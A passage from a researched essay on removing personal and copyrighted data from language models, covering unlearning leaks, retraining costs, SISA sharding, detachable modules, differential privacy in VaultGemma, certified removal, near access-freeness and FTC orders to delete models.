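The argument is strongest for the forum member, whose complaint is about use. It is weaker for the woman, because whether someone can extract her address depends on the weights, regardless of which data produced them. Batches of other people's text also seem unlikely to teach a model her exact address, and the forging experiment used digits, which are largely interchangeable. An extracted address can show that unlearning failed. To show that it succeeded, a developer that fine-tuned its model needs both a record of what it did and the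 results of serious attempts to recover the data, because an unlearning method can be run as described and still fail.

### What the change gives away

Unlearning can itself reveal what a developer deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) first showed that someone who compares a model's outputs before and after an update can infer which record is missing. On models that generalise well, this comparison often worked better than ordinary membership inference. It also worked when the developer deleted a group of records together, so processing requests in monthly batches isn't a complete defence.

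In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) recovered deleted text even though the new model had been through exact unlearning and had never seen that text. Their method favours words to which the old model, from before unlearning, assigns a higher probability than the new one does. On MUSE, using the small language model Phi-1.5, they reproduced 22.4% of the deleted passages exactly, compared with 10.1% using the old model alone and 0.4% using the new one alone. With the larger Llama2-7B, the gain over the old model alone was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%. They obtained similar improvements on a simulated set of medical records.

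The attack requires the first part of each passage and access to both models' probabilities. A company that runs its own chatbot can withdraw the old model and keep probabilities private, although an attacker may have saved some earlier. A developer that publishes weights can't recall the old version, so releasing a retrained one may expose the woman more than before. The leak comes from the old model, which still holds her data, and comparing it with the new one helps an attacker find that data.

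It is sometimes possible to identify what a model has forgotten without seeing the version from before unlearning. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with small image classifiers, identifying the forgotten class. This reveals a category, not a person's record, but a clinic that removed every case of one disease from a diagnostic model might not want outsiders to know which disease.

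Unlearning can also weaken the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) and *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) both found that comparing the model before and after unlearning makes it easier to tell whose data the developer kept. This gives some support to Pesch's concern that removing one person's data may expose others, although the experiments detected only that records were in the training data and didn't extract their contents.

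## Retraining without the data

A developer that wants more certainty than fine-tuning gives can delete the woman's 40 pages from its dataset and train a new model. The training has to start from random weights, not from a version of the old model. No step of the new training then uses the pages, so the new weights can't retain anything from them.

Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different weights, and there is no single correct set of weights for the developer to aim at. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define exact unlearning by probabilities. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set T of possible models,

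P(U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T) = P(A(D without F) ∈ T).

Exact unlearning requires that training on all the data and then unlearning the part to be erased be exactly as likely to produce any given model as training without that part. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between these probabilities. A developer can't prove from the final weights that it met the exact condition, but Bourtoule and colleagues suggest that authorities could audit its code.

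### What a full run costs

Retraining a small model is affordable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) estimates that fully training a model with 6.9 billion weights costs about $35,000. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a larger open model that took about 250,000 hours of chip time and €500,000. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training a leading 2025 model costs $20 million to $100 million, mostly for hardware, and that full operating costs could add 50% to 100%.

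Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the number of operations in a training run into dollars with the formula

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost between about $120 million and $560 million, assuming a chip that has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, runs at 15% to 35% of capacity during pre-training, and costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) also reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for this year's frontier models, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

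Retraining a model costs far less than developing it, because only the final run has to be repeated. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat to leave out 40 pages.

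Even so, retraining every month at $200 million a run would cost $2.4 billion a year. If each run removed the data of 10,000 people, it would still cost $20,000 per person. Organisations therefore often process deletion requests in batches and may keep the data for months while they wait, as Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*.

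A cheaper option is to wait for the next model, which the developer will probably train anyway. Leaving out the 40 pages takes little work beyond finding them. But the old model still holds the woman's address until the developer retires it, and a filter would have to block the address in the meantime.

### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to give the same guarantee with less retraining. The developer has to set it up before the original training:

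1. Split the training data at random into S shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
3. Divide each shard into R slices and add them one at a time. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then train on the first two and save again, and so on. Each saved copy is a checkpoint.
4. To answer a question, run all S models and combine their predictions, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.

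To delete a record, the developer finds its shard and slice, goes back to the last checkpoint saved before training on that slice, and resumes training without the record. The developer also has to discard the later checkpoints, which were trained on the record. The models for the other shards don't need to change because they were never trained on it.

For one randomly placed record, sharding reduces the work to 1/S of a full run. With slicing, the developer has to repeat on average only

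2/3 + 1/(3R)

of the training for that shard. With 20 shards and 50 slices, one deletion costs about 3.4% of a full run.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On purchase records from a shopping dataset, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletions 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On the ImageNet photographs, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs whose correct class was among the system's top five guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points, because each model had too few examples of each class.

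The accuracy loss on another image task fell to less than one point when the model was first trained on public data and SISA was used only for the later training. That wouldn't help the woman, because her pages came from the public web and the starting model would probably have been trained on them.

SISA would be awkward for a large chatbot. With 20 shards, each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the system would have to run all 20 to produce each token. More shards mean less retraining for each deletion, but the developer then has more models to train and maintain, as Ren and colleagues point out. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also describes sharding as impractical for a model already trained and deployed in the ordinary way.

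The guarantee also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on what the models have produced, and *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA is exact under that assumption. The woman may well be asking because she saw the chatbot print her address, in which case her request does depend on the output. The paper obtains a guarantee for such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another, so that a record can be in more than one.

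### Forty pages in 20 shards

The woman's data are in 40 places, which removes most of SISA's advantage. Any one page misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so k scattered pages all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The expected number of shards that contain at least one page, and that the developer must therefore retrain, is

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

With 20 shards and 40 pages, this gives 20 × (1 − 0.95^40), or about 17.4 shards, so the developer would have to retrain 87% of the system for one person. Slicing helps less than before because many shards hold several of her pages, and the developer has to go back to the earliest page in each shard.

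The cost changes greatly with the arrangement of the data. These figures assume that training time is proportional to the amount of data, as Bourtoule and colleagues found in their tests:

| Arrangement of the 40 pages | Expected work, as a share of a full run |
|---|---|
| Scattered over 20 shards, no slices | 87% |
| Scattered over 20 shards, many slices | about 71% |
| Scattered over 1,000 shards, no slices | 3.9% |
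| All in one of 20 shards, no slices | 5% |
| All in the last of 50 slices in one of 20 shards | 0.2% |

With a thousand shards, the deletion would take little computation, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five points with over 20 shards, even on simple tasks.

Keeping a person's data together avoids that problem, and for some people it is easy. The forum member's posts are all under one account, and the newspaper's articles are on one website. The woman's pages are harder to group because they are by different writers, and nobody knew when the developer built the dataset that she would ask for deletion. To group pages by person in advance, the developer would have to work out whom every page is about, and so compile an index of private individuals. A page may also belong in several people's groups.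 A story about the fundraiser, for example, may name its organisers and the woman's relatives, who also appear on other pages. The developer could more easily group near-identical copies of a text, which doesn't require knowing whom the text is about and would bring at least some of the 40 pages together.

Grouping each person's data doesn't help much if many people request erasure at once. If 60 people each have all their data in one of 20 shards chosen at random, their requests affect about 95% of the shards. This agrees with experiments by Bourtoule and colleagues, in which the time savings disappeared above about three requests per shard.

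A developer can also group people's data by how likely they are to request deletion. In a simulation of a company with users in three countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The researchers warn that people a model treats unfairly may be especially likely to request deletion, and that grouping their data could make the predictions less fair.

### Detachable modules

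A newer design lets an operator delete a whole dataset without retraining anything. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. They then made seven copies of part of that model, called modules, and trained each on a different dataset, such as news, code or Reddit posts. The public model's weights stayed fixed during this training, and no module was trained on another module's data. For each token, a component called a router selects which modules to use.

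To withdraw the news dataset from FlexOlmo, the operator deletes the news module and its entry in the router. In a test, this made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. The full model averaged 52.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. But the design gives up some quality. A smaller version with four datasets scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, with twice the compute, scored 51.5.

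The operator can also leave a module out for some users and include it for others. That is closer to suppression, because the operator keeps the module's weights and can use them again. Deleting the module is removal, but the remaining router entries may still reflect it if the operator ran FlexOlmo's optional last step, which tunes the router with all the modules in place. For exact unlearning, the operator would have to repeat that step after the deletion or skip it from the start. Either option takes little compute compared with training the modules.

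A newspaper could withdraw its articles completely if they were the only ones used to train a module. The forum member's posts would share a module with other people's, so the operator would have to retrain that module without the member's posts. This would be much less work than starting again, because each module trained on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model used.

FlexOlmo helps the woman less. Her 40 pages might be in the news module, the forum module and the public model. Nobody can detach the public model, because every module depends on it. To remove a page from it, the operator would have to train a new public model and then retrain every module.

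Removing a module also doesn't guarantee that the model will never output the texts the module was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from FlexOlmo's mathematics dataset and checked whether any of ten attempts came close to the original continuation. FlexOlmo with the mathematics module reproduced 0.7% of the documents, but the public model, which had never trained on them, reproduced 0.1%. The researchers think those texts were predictable from their openings.

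### The records nobody listed

Exact unlearning applies only to the records on the developer's list, and a search for her name won't find a page that misspells it or leaves it out. If the developer finds 39 of the 40 pages, retraining without those 39 meets the definition, even though the new model is still trained on the last page. The model is less likely to memorise the address from one page than from 40, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

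Some approximate methods can work from an incomplete list of the data to be removed. Newatia and colleagues report that theirs could correct a model after they had identified only 10% of the corrupted training examples. Exact retraining without that 10% would leave the other 90% of the corrupted examples in the training data. It isn't clear that their result would carry over to removing data about a person, because corrupted examples can share a fault that the method learns to counteract, while pages about one woman may have little in common except her.

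If another user quotes one of the forum member's posts in a reply, deleting everything under his account leaves the quotation in the training data. The quotation is still his personal data if it identifies him, even though someone else posted it. Copyright law, by contrast, permits some quotations from the newspaper's article. Before retraining, the developer has to decide which copies it must delete. Even if it deletes all of them, the new model may still infer the woman's street from a page about her sister.

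Retraining also doesn't change other models that learned from the old one. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often to make a smaller, cheaper product. If the company distilled a small chatbot from the old model, it would have to generate new outputs with the retrained model and train the chatbot again on those.

It can't do that for models that belong to other companies. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new defences have since cut the data such campaigns obtain by around 90% to 99%. The woman's address could reach a distilled model if it appeared in the collected outputs, which is unlikely for a private person. A well-known song lyric is more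 likely to be passed on.

If the developer published the old weights, it can notify the people who downloaded them, but neither retraining nor an order to destroy its own copy would affect the downloaded copies.

### When deletion exposes the people who stay

Perfect retraining can even harm people who never asked for deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) start with the example of a median in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose a clinic holds the ages of five patients, 31, 38, 45, 52 and 60, and publishes the median, 45. The oldest patient has her data deleted. The clinic recalculates from the remaining four, taking the lower of the two middle values, and publishes 38. She now knows another patient's exact age, which she couldn't have learned without having her own data deleted.

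The median reveals someone's age even before any deletion, so one could attribute the leak to the median itself. The researchers therefore constructed a task in which a single answer can be safe. The dataset contains people's records and marker records that an attacker controls. The task is to answer a batch of questions about the people, such as how many have a certain property, and the number of markers determines which batch. An algorithm can protect everyone by adding random noise to one batch of answers while keeping them accurate.

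The attacker then deletes the markers one by one. After each deletion, perfect retraining gives the answers the task requires for the new dataset, so the attacker eventually receives every batch. From these answers, the attacker can reconstruct almost all the other people's records. The number of markers can be tiny compared with the number of people. The proof covers any unlearning method that gives the same results as retraining on this task, however fast the method is.

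The result applies to a specially built task, and the researchers say that existing unlearning algorithms aren't necessarily bad. A language model doesn't output precise answers to a fixed list of questions about its training data. The attack also needs a new output after each of several deletions that the attacker chose. If a company handles thousands of people's requests together by training one new model, an attacker has far less to compare.

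Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard. What a system publishes after deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining people that an attacker couldn't already work out from the first output and the deleted records. A published total can meet this standard if the operator just subtracts the deleted person's value, but the exact median can't. The standard protects only the people who stay, since anyone who compares the totals from before and after the deletion learns the deleted value.

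The result gives some theoretical support to Pesch's concern about other people's data. But other people's privacy isn't among the exceptions listed in Article 17(3). The risk is therefore a better reason for the developer to be careful about how often it releases retrained models than for it to leave the woman's data in the old one.

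## Differential privacy and certified removal

A developer can also limit what a model learns from any one record before anybody asks for deletion. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a limit of this kind on the training procedure. Let A be the procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set T of possible models,

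P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ.

For example, T could be the set of all models that give the woman's address at least once in a hundred attempts. If training without one of her pages has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, training with that page has a chance of at most e^ε in a million, plus δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1, and about 7.4 if ε is 2. The δ allows for rare cases in which the limit fails, and developers set it very low.

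The limit holds for every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. Compressing the weights or fine-tuning them on other data can't weaken it, unless the new data include the protected record. Both methods brought back a lot of material that developers thought their models had unlearned.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method changes ordinary training in two ways. It shortens the gradient of any example that would move the weights too far, and it adds random noise to the total for each batch:

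w ← w − (η/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise).

Here gᵢ is the gradient for example i, C the maximum gradient length after clipping, B the batch size and η the step size. The noise has a standard deviation of σC for each weight. Clipping ensures that one example can change the total by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a σ of about 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 examples. The method adds noise to every weight, so over a billion weights the noise has a total length of around 19,000 times C. The gradients of 518,000 examples can outweigh that noise, but those of a few thousand can't, which is why private training needs enormous batches. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, advise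 developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would choose without privacy.

### Forty pages at ε = 0.1

Suppose a developer achieves ε = 0.1 for each page, with δ = 0. To compare training with and without all the woman's pages, imagine taking them out one at a time. Each step can change the probabilities by a factor of e^0.1, so 40 steps can change them by

e^(40 × 0.1) = e^4,

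or about 55, compared with 1.1 for a single page.

The remaining protection depends on what someone wants to find out. An observer might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that all of a person's pages were in the training data and a 50% chance that none were. If the person had only one page, studying the model could raise the observer's estimate that it was included to at most 52.5%. If she had 40 pages, the estimate that they were included could rise to as much as 98%.

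Her address is better protected. If a model trained without her pages had a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question with her address, training on the 40 pages could raise that chance to at most 55 in a million, so a stranger who asked once would almost certainly not get it.

However, the factor grows exponentially with the number of pages. At ε = 2 per page, 40 pages give a factor of e^80, a 35-digit number that is too large to be a useful limit.

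That doesn't mean the model would leak her address, because the formula gives only the worst case. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated some facts more often than others. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or lower, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. This is encouraging for someone who appears on 40 pages, but the model was small and the set of facts tiny. A developer who relied on such results would again be relying on tests rather than the guarantee.

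### What counts as one record

The value of ε means little without the unit it protects. The table shows how many units the developer would have to count for the woman and for the forum member, assuming he wrote 300 posts.

| One unit is | The woman | The forum member |
|---|---|---|
| a page or post | 40 units | 300 units |
| everything from one account or website | up to 40 units | 1 unit, apart from quotations by others |
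| everything about one person | 1 unit | 1 unit |

Sinha and McKenna say that when it is clear which data belong to which user, protecting each user would be better than protecting each piece of text. That would suit the forum member. But a user in this sense is someone who supplied data, and the woman wrote none of the 40 pages that mention her. Article 17 gives rights to the person the data are about, so only the last row of the table matches her claim.

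Differential privacy is hardest to achieve when it must protect everything about a person instead of one page. Grouping pages by person is as difficult here as it is for retraining, and the model would learn less because the noise would have to hide more.

### The largest private language model

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Long documents take up several sequences, and short ones share a sequence. The training mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Under this guarantee, a single page that appeared seven times could therefore change an output's probability by a factor as high as e^14, or about 1.2 million, ignoring δ.

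According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma retains essentially nothing about a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. The woman's address appears in at least 40 places, so she can't rely on the guarantee.

The measured results are better than the guarantee alone would suggest. The VaultGemma Team ran the usual test for memorisation on about a million samples of training text, giving the model 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. The team found no copies, even when it counted outputs that differed from the original by up to 10%. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation. The test detects only copied passages, so it wouldn't detect an address that the model gave in a different sentence.

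The privacy has a price in ability. These are percentages of correct answers on three standard tests, with GPT-2 as an older comparison:

| | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts VaultGemma roughly level with ordinary models from five years earlier.

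A private model also makes more things up. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before the Wikipedia articles on those topics existed. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3. The automatic checker is imperfect, but human raters also found more errors when the researchers fine-tuned another model privately.

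The researchers attribute this to noise, which spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The errors matter legally because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. A developer that trained with differential privacy to avoid holding the woman's address might get a model that produces more false stories like the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. The experiments didn't test questions about private people, so this is only a risk.

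VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly published language model trained privately from the start. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a way to fine-tune Gemma models privately on a company's own data. This protects the records in the fine-tuning data, such as a hospital's files. It wouldn't help the woman if her pages were in the original training data, because private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised. The VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

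### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, apply the same kind of limit to deletion. Let M be a procedure that updates a trained model to remove a record x. It achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, record x and set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

After certified removal, the updated model is statistically close to one retrained without the record. The parameter ε limits how much the two can differ, and if ε is 0, the removal is exact. A looser version adds a second parameter, δ, as in differential privacy. Unlike the fine-tuning methods, certified removal comes with a proof that the two models are close, so the developer doesn't have to retrain a model for comparison.

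Guo and colleagues prove this for linear models, such as logistic regression, which add up the input values after multiplying each by a weight. They require a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. The loss then has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and deleting a record moves that point slightly. The developer estimates the new position with

w⁻ = w + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the record's contribution to the gradient and H describes how the loss curves on the remaining data.

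The estimate is usually slightly off, and even a tiny error can reveal that a record was in the training data. For example, a model might have one weight that is exactly zero unless it was trained on a certain record. If an update makes that weight very small but not zero, it still shows that the record was there. To hide such errors, the developer adds a large enough random term to the loss during the original training. The errors add up with each deletion, and when they exceed a limit set in advance, the developer has to retrain.

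For models that qualify, the method is practical. On a set of scene photographs, Guo and colleagues built a classifier that could process more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for one that supported no deletions. Removing data took about half a second, while retraining took about two minutes.

The proof mostly doesn't cover large neural networks because their loss has many low points rather than a single one, and training without a record could end at a different low point. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support such losses. The matrix H would also be too large to use, with 10^18 entries for a model of VaultGemma's size.

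A partial solution is to apply certified removal only to a linear last layer. The rest of the scene classifier was trained on public photographs that nobody would ask to have deleted. As with SISA, this doesn't help if the public data include the woman's pages. The other option is to train the rest of the network with differential privacy and add its ε to that of certified removal. On photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1 and an allowance of ten deletions, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a fully private network.

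More recent theory has the same emphasis. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) deals with generalised linear models. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) prove that their method is optimal for squared loss, but their aim is to correct biased models, and they don't require the result to be independent of the deleted data. Some newer certified methods cover neural networks, but most of these assume that the loss is smooth, according to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026). One method avoids that assumption by adding noise to the weights, but the model can get noticeably worse as the number of weights grows.

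### If the model is private, is there anything to erase?

If a developer trains a model with differential privacy, a removal procedure that does nothing can meet the definition of certified removal, because the unchanged model is already close to one trained without the record. The developer could then claim to have complied with the woman's request before receiving it.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues support this on legal grounds, arguing that anonymising someone's data satisfies the right to be forgotten, so the law doesn't require a developer to remove every influence of the data on a model. The Austrian decision about the insurance company also supports this conclusion. Differential privacy could also be good evidence that the chance of obtaining personal data from the weights is insignificant, as the EDPB's anonymity test requires, because its guarantee covers attacks that nobody has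 tested.

Their own method applies the idea to the training data. The developer anonymises a copy of the dataset, trains a base model on it, and then fine-tunes that model on the original data to make the product. When someone asks for deletion, the developer goes back to the base model and fine-tunes it again without that person's records. Those records can affect the new model only through the anonymised copy.

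In one variant, the developer sorts similar records into groups of at least k and shuffles identifying details, such as age and postcode, within each group. Nobody can then match a record to the right person with a probability above 1/k. This works for tables, and the researchers tested their method on tables and images. It would be much harder to apply to web pages, which don't list identifying details in labelled columns. The shuffling also leaves the sensitive details unchanged. If everyone in a group has the same illness, an observer learns the woman's illness without knowing which record is hers.

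Someone who asked for deletion may reasonably object that they received a limit on a probability instead. The EDPB hasn't said what chance is insignificant, so nobody can say whether even a strict limit such as ε = 0.1 is low enough. The limit also compares the model with one trained without the person's data, which might still infer the illness from other people's pages. Nobody can determine ε from the finished weights, so the developer would have to show that its code clipped the gradients and added the noise as described.

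I think the anonymity argument is nevertheless right in principle, provided the unit of privacy is the person and ε is small. Article 17 concerns personal data, and a model that would be almost the same without someone contains very little information about them. The forum member's complaint about use is also weaker here, because such a model is like a survey average that barely depends on any one respondent. The developer would still have to delete his posts from its training dataset.

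No language model discussed here meets both conditions. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual sequences, and in the worst case it gives no protection to information that appears in 40 of them.

When many people request erasure, a separate guarantee for each person should be enough, because each person's right concerns their own data. A joint guarantee requires more noise. To certify the removal of ten records together, Guo and colleagues trained their fully private network with a tenth of the intended ε. Doing the same for 10,000 people would mean dividing ε by 10,000, which would add too much noise for the network to learn anything useful.

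### Near access-freeness and copyright

The newspaper could ask for a similar guarantee about its article. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed one called near access-freeness. It compares the developer's model p with a "safe" model that never had access to the copyrighted work. In its main form, p is k-near access-free if, for every work, prompt x and output y,

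p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x).

If the safe model would produce a passage from the article by chance once in 10^30 attempts, with k = 10, p would produce it at most about once in 10^27.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and train a separate model on each half. To answer a prompt, the system gives each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. A text that only one model has memorised usually gets a very low probability.

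The definition proposed by Vyas and colleagues is a form of output suppression with a mathematical limit. Weights that encoded the entire training set would violate differential privacy but could still satisfy their definition, as long as the outputs were different enough from the training data. They deliberately do not address copying during training. A developer who satisfied the definition would therefore comply with only the output part of an order like the one in Munich, which also prohibited storing the lyrics.

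The guarantee for outputs has gaps too. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still allow word-for-word copying. Suppose one of the two models always answers "a village raises money for a sick neighbour" with the newspaper's article. It gives every other text a probability of zero, so the lower of the two probabilities is zero for everything except the article, and after rescaling the system prints the article every time. The value of k for that prompt is so high that the limit is useless. Cohen also shows that even when k is low for every prompt, a user can still reconstruct the training data by asking many questions, because each answer may leak a little. These proofs use specially designed models, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice.

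A developer might argue that a safe model would have produced the same passage from another website's copy of the article. Cohen also cites a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who say it is no defence to infringement that you would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else.

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue that near access-freeness and differential privacy are too strict for copyright, because copyright lets people reuse facts, ideas and sometimes wording, as in a parody. They also find both too lenient, because a model that never saw the original can learn the same wording from a copy or a long quotation.

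Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, but proves that differential privacy protects careful users if the wording of each copyrighted work appears in at most one item of the training data. The local newspaper's story doesn't meet this condition, because other sites copied it. Cohen considers it feasible, though expensive, to prepare tens of thousands of items this way, but hopeless to do so for the data needed to train a large model from scratch.

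Even then the limit is loose. If β is the chance that a careful user would copy a work with a model that never had access to it, the chance with the real model is at most

(e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ,

where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the dataset. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the first term multiplies β by about 30 million. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical, but expects that further assumptions could improve it greatly.

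If the newspaper's article appeared only once in the training data, differential privacy would keep its wording out of the weights, which near access-freeness can't do. But differential privacy would also keep the model from learning the article's facts, which the newspaper doesn't own.

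## What regulators and courts have required developers to delete or block

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models, mostly small ones that recognised faces or served a single app. With large language models, regulators and litigants have focused on outputs, stored files and what companies tell the public. As of 5 December 2026, no data protection authority appears to have ordered a developer to erase anyone's data from such a model's weights. The nearest equivalents are the Munich copyright rulings against OpenAI and Suno. The Suno ruling carries a penalty of €250,000 per breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026).

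### Models that companies had to destroy

The best-known model deletion order came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public pictures to develop face recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. For part of that time, Everalbum told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. It also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. The FTC treated both the face recognition statement and the broken deletion promise as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

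The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete face embeddings (lists of numbers derived from a face) made without consent, along with any "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its Ever app. Adding a filter or fine-tuning a model would not satisfy that wording, because Everalbum would still have developed the model partly from the photos.

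The FTC had used similar wording in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook data (Mintz, 2024). Other companies had kept their algorithms, and Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order a course correction.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer, but the order didn't require anyone outside the company to inspect its models. Posing as a customer would not reveal a copy of a model on a backup disk. After a comment from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, the FTC promised in *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021) to publish the company's compliance report. In that report, Paravision (Everalbum's new name) covered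 the deletions in one sentence confirming that it had submitted the statements on time. It added that it hadn't trained the technology it sells on data from the app.

The next case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that Kurbo collected names, birth dates and health details from children under 13 without proper parental consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which allows fines for a first offence. In March 2022 a court approved a settlement under which the companies paid $1.5 million. They also had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data, and the data itself unless parents later consented to its use. The companies had to report on their compliance, but according to an analysis on JD Supra, nothing indicated whether they had any such algorithms.

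Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. It charged Rite Aid with unfair practices and with breaching a 2010 order on data security. The settlement, announced in December 2023, bans the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must also delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*, the company must confirm the deletion in writing. Its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

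Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose model deletion on a company that contested it.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to use this remedy. In December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, because the order burdened innovation. The order had not required model deletion, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) interprets the withdrawal as a sign of a wider change. Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He kept the option open but said a remedy must solve the problem.

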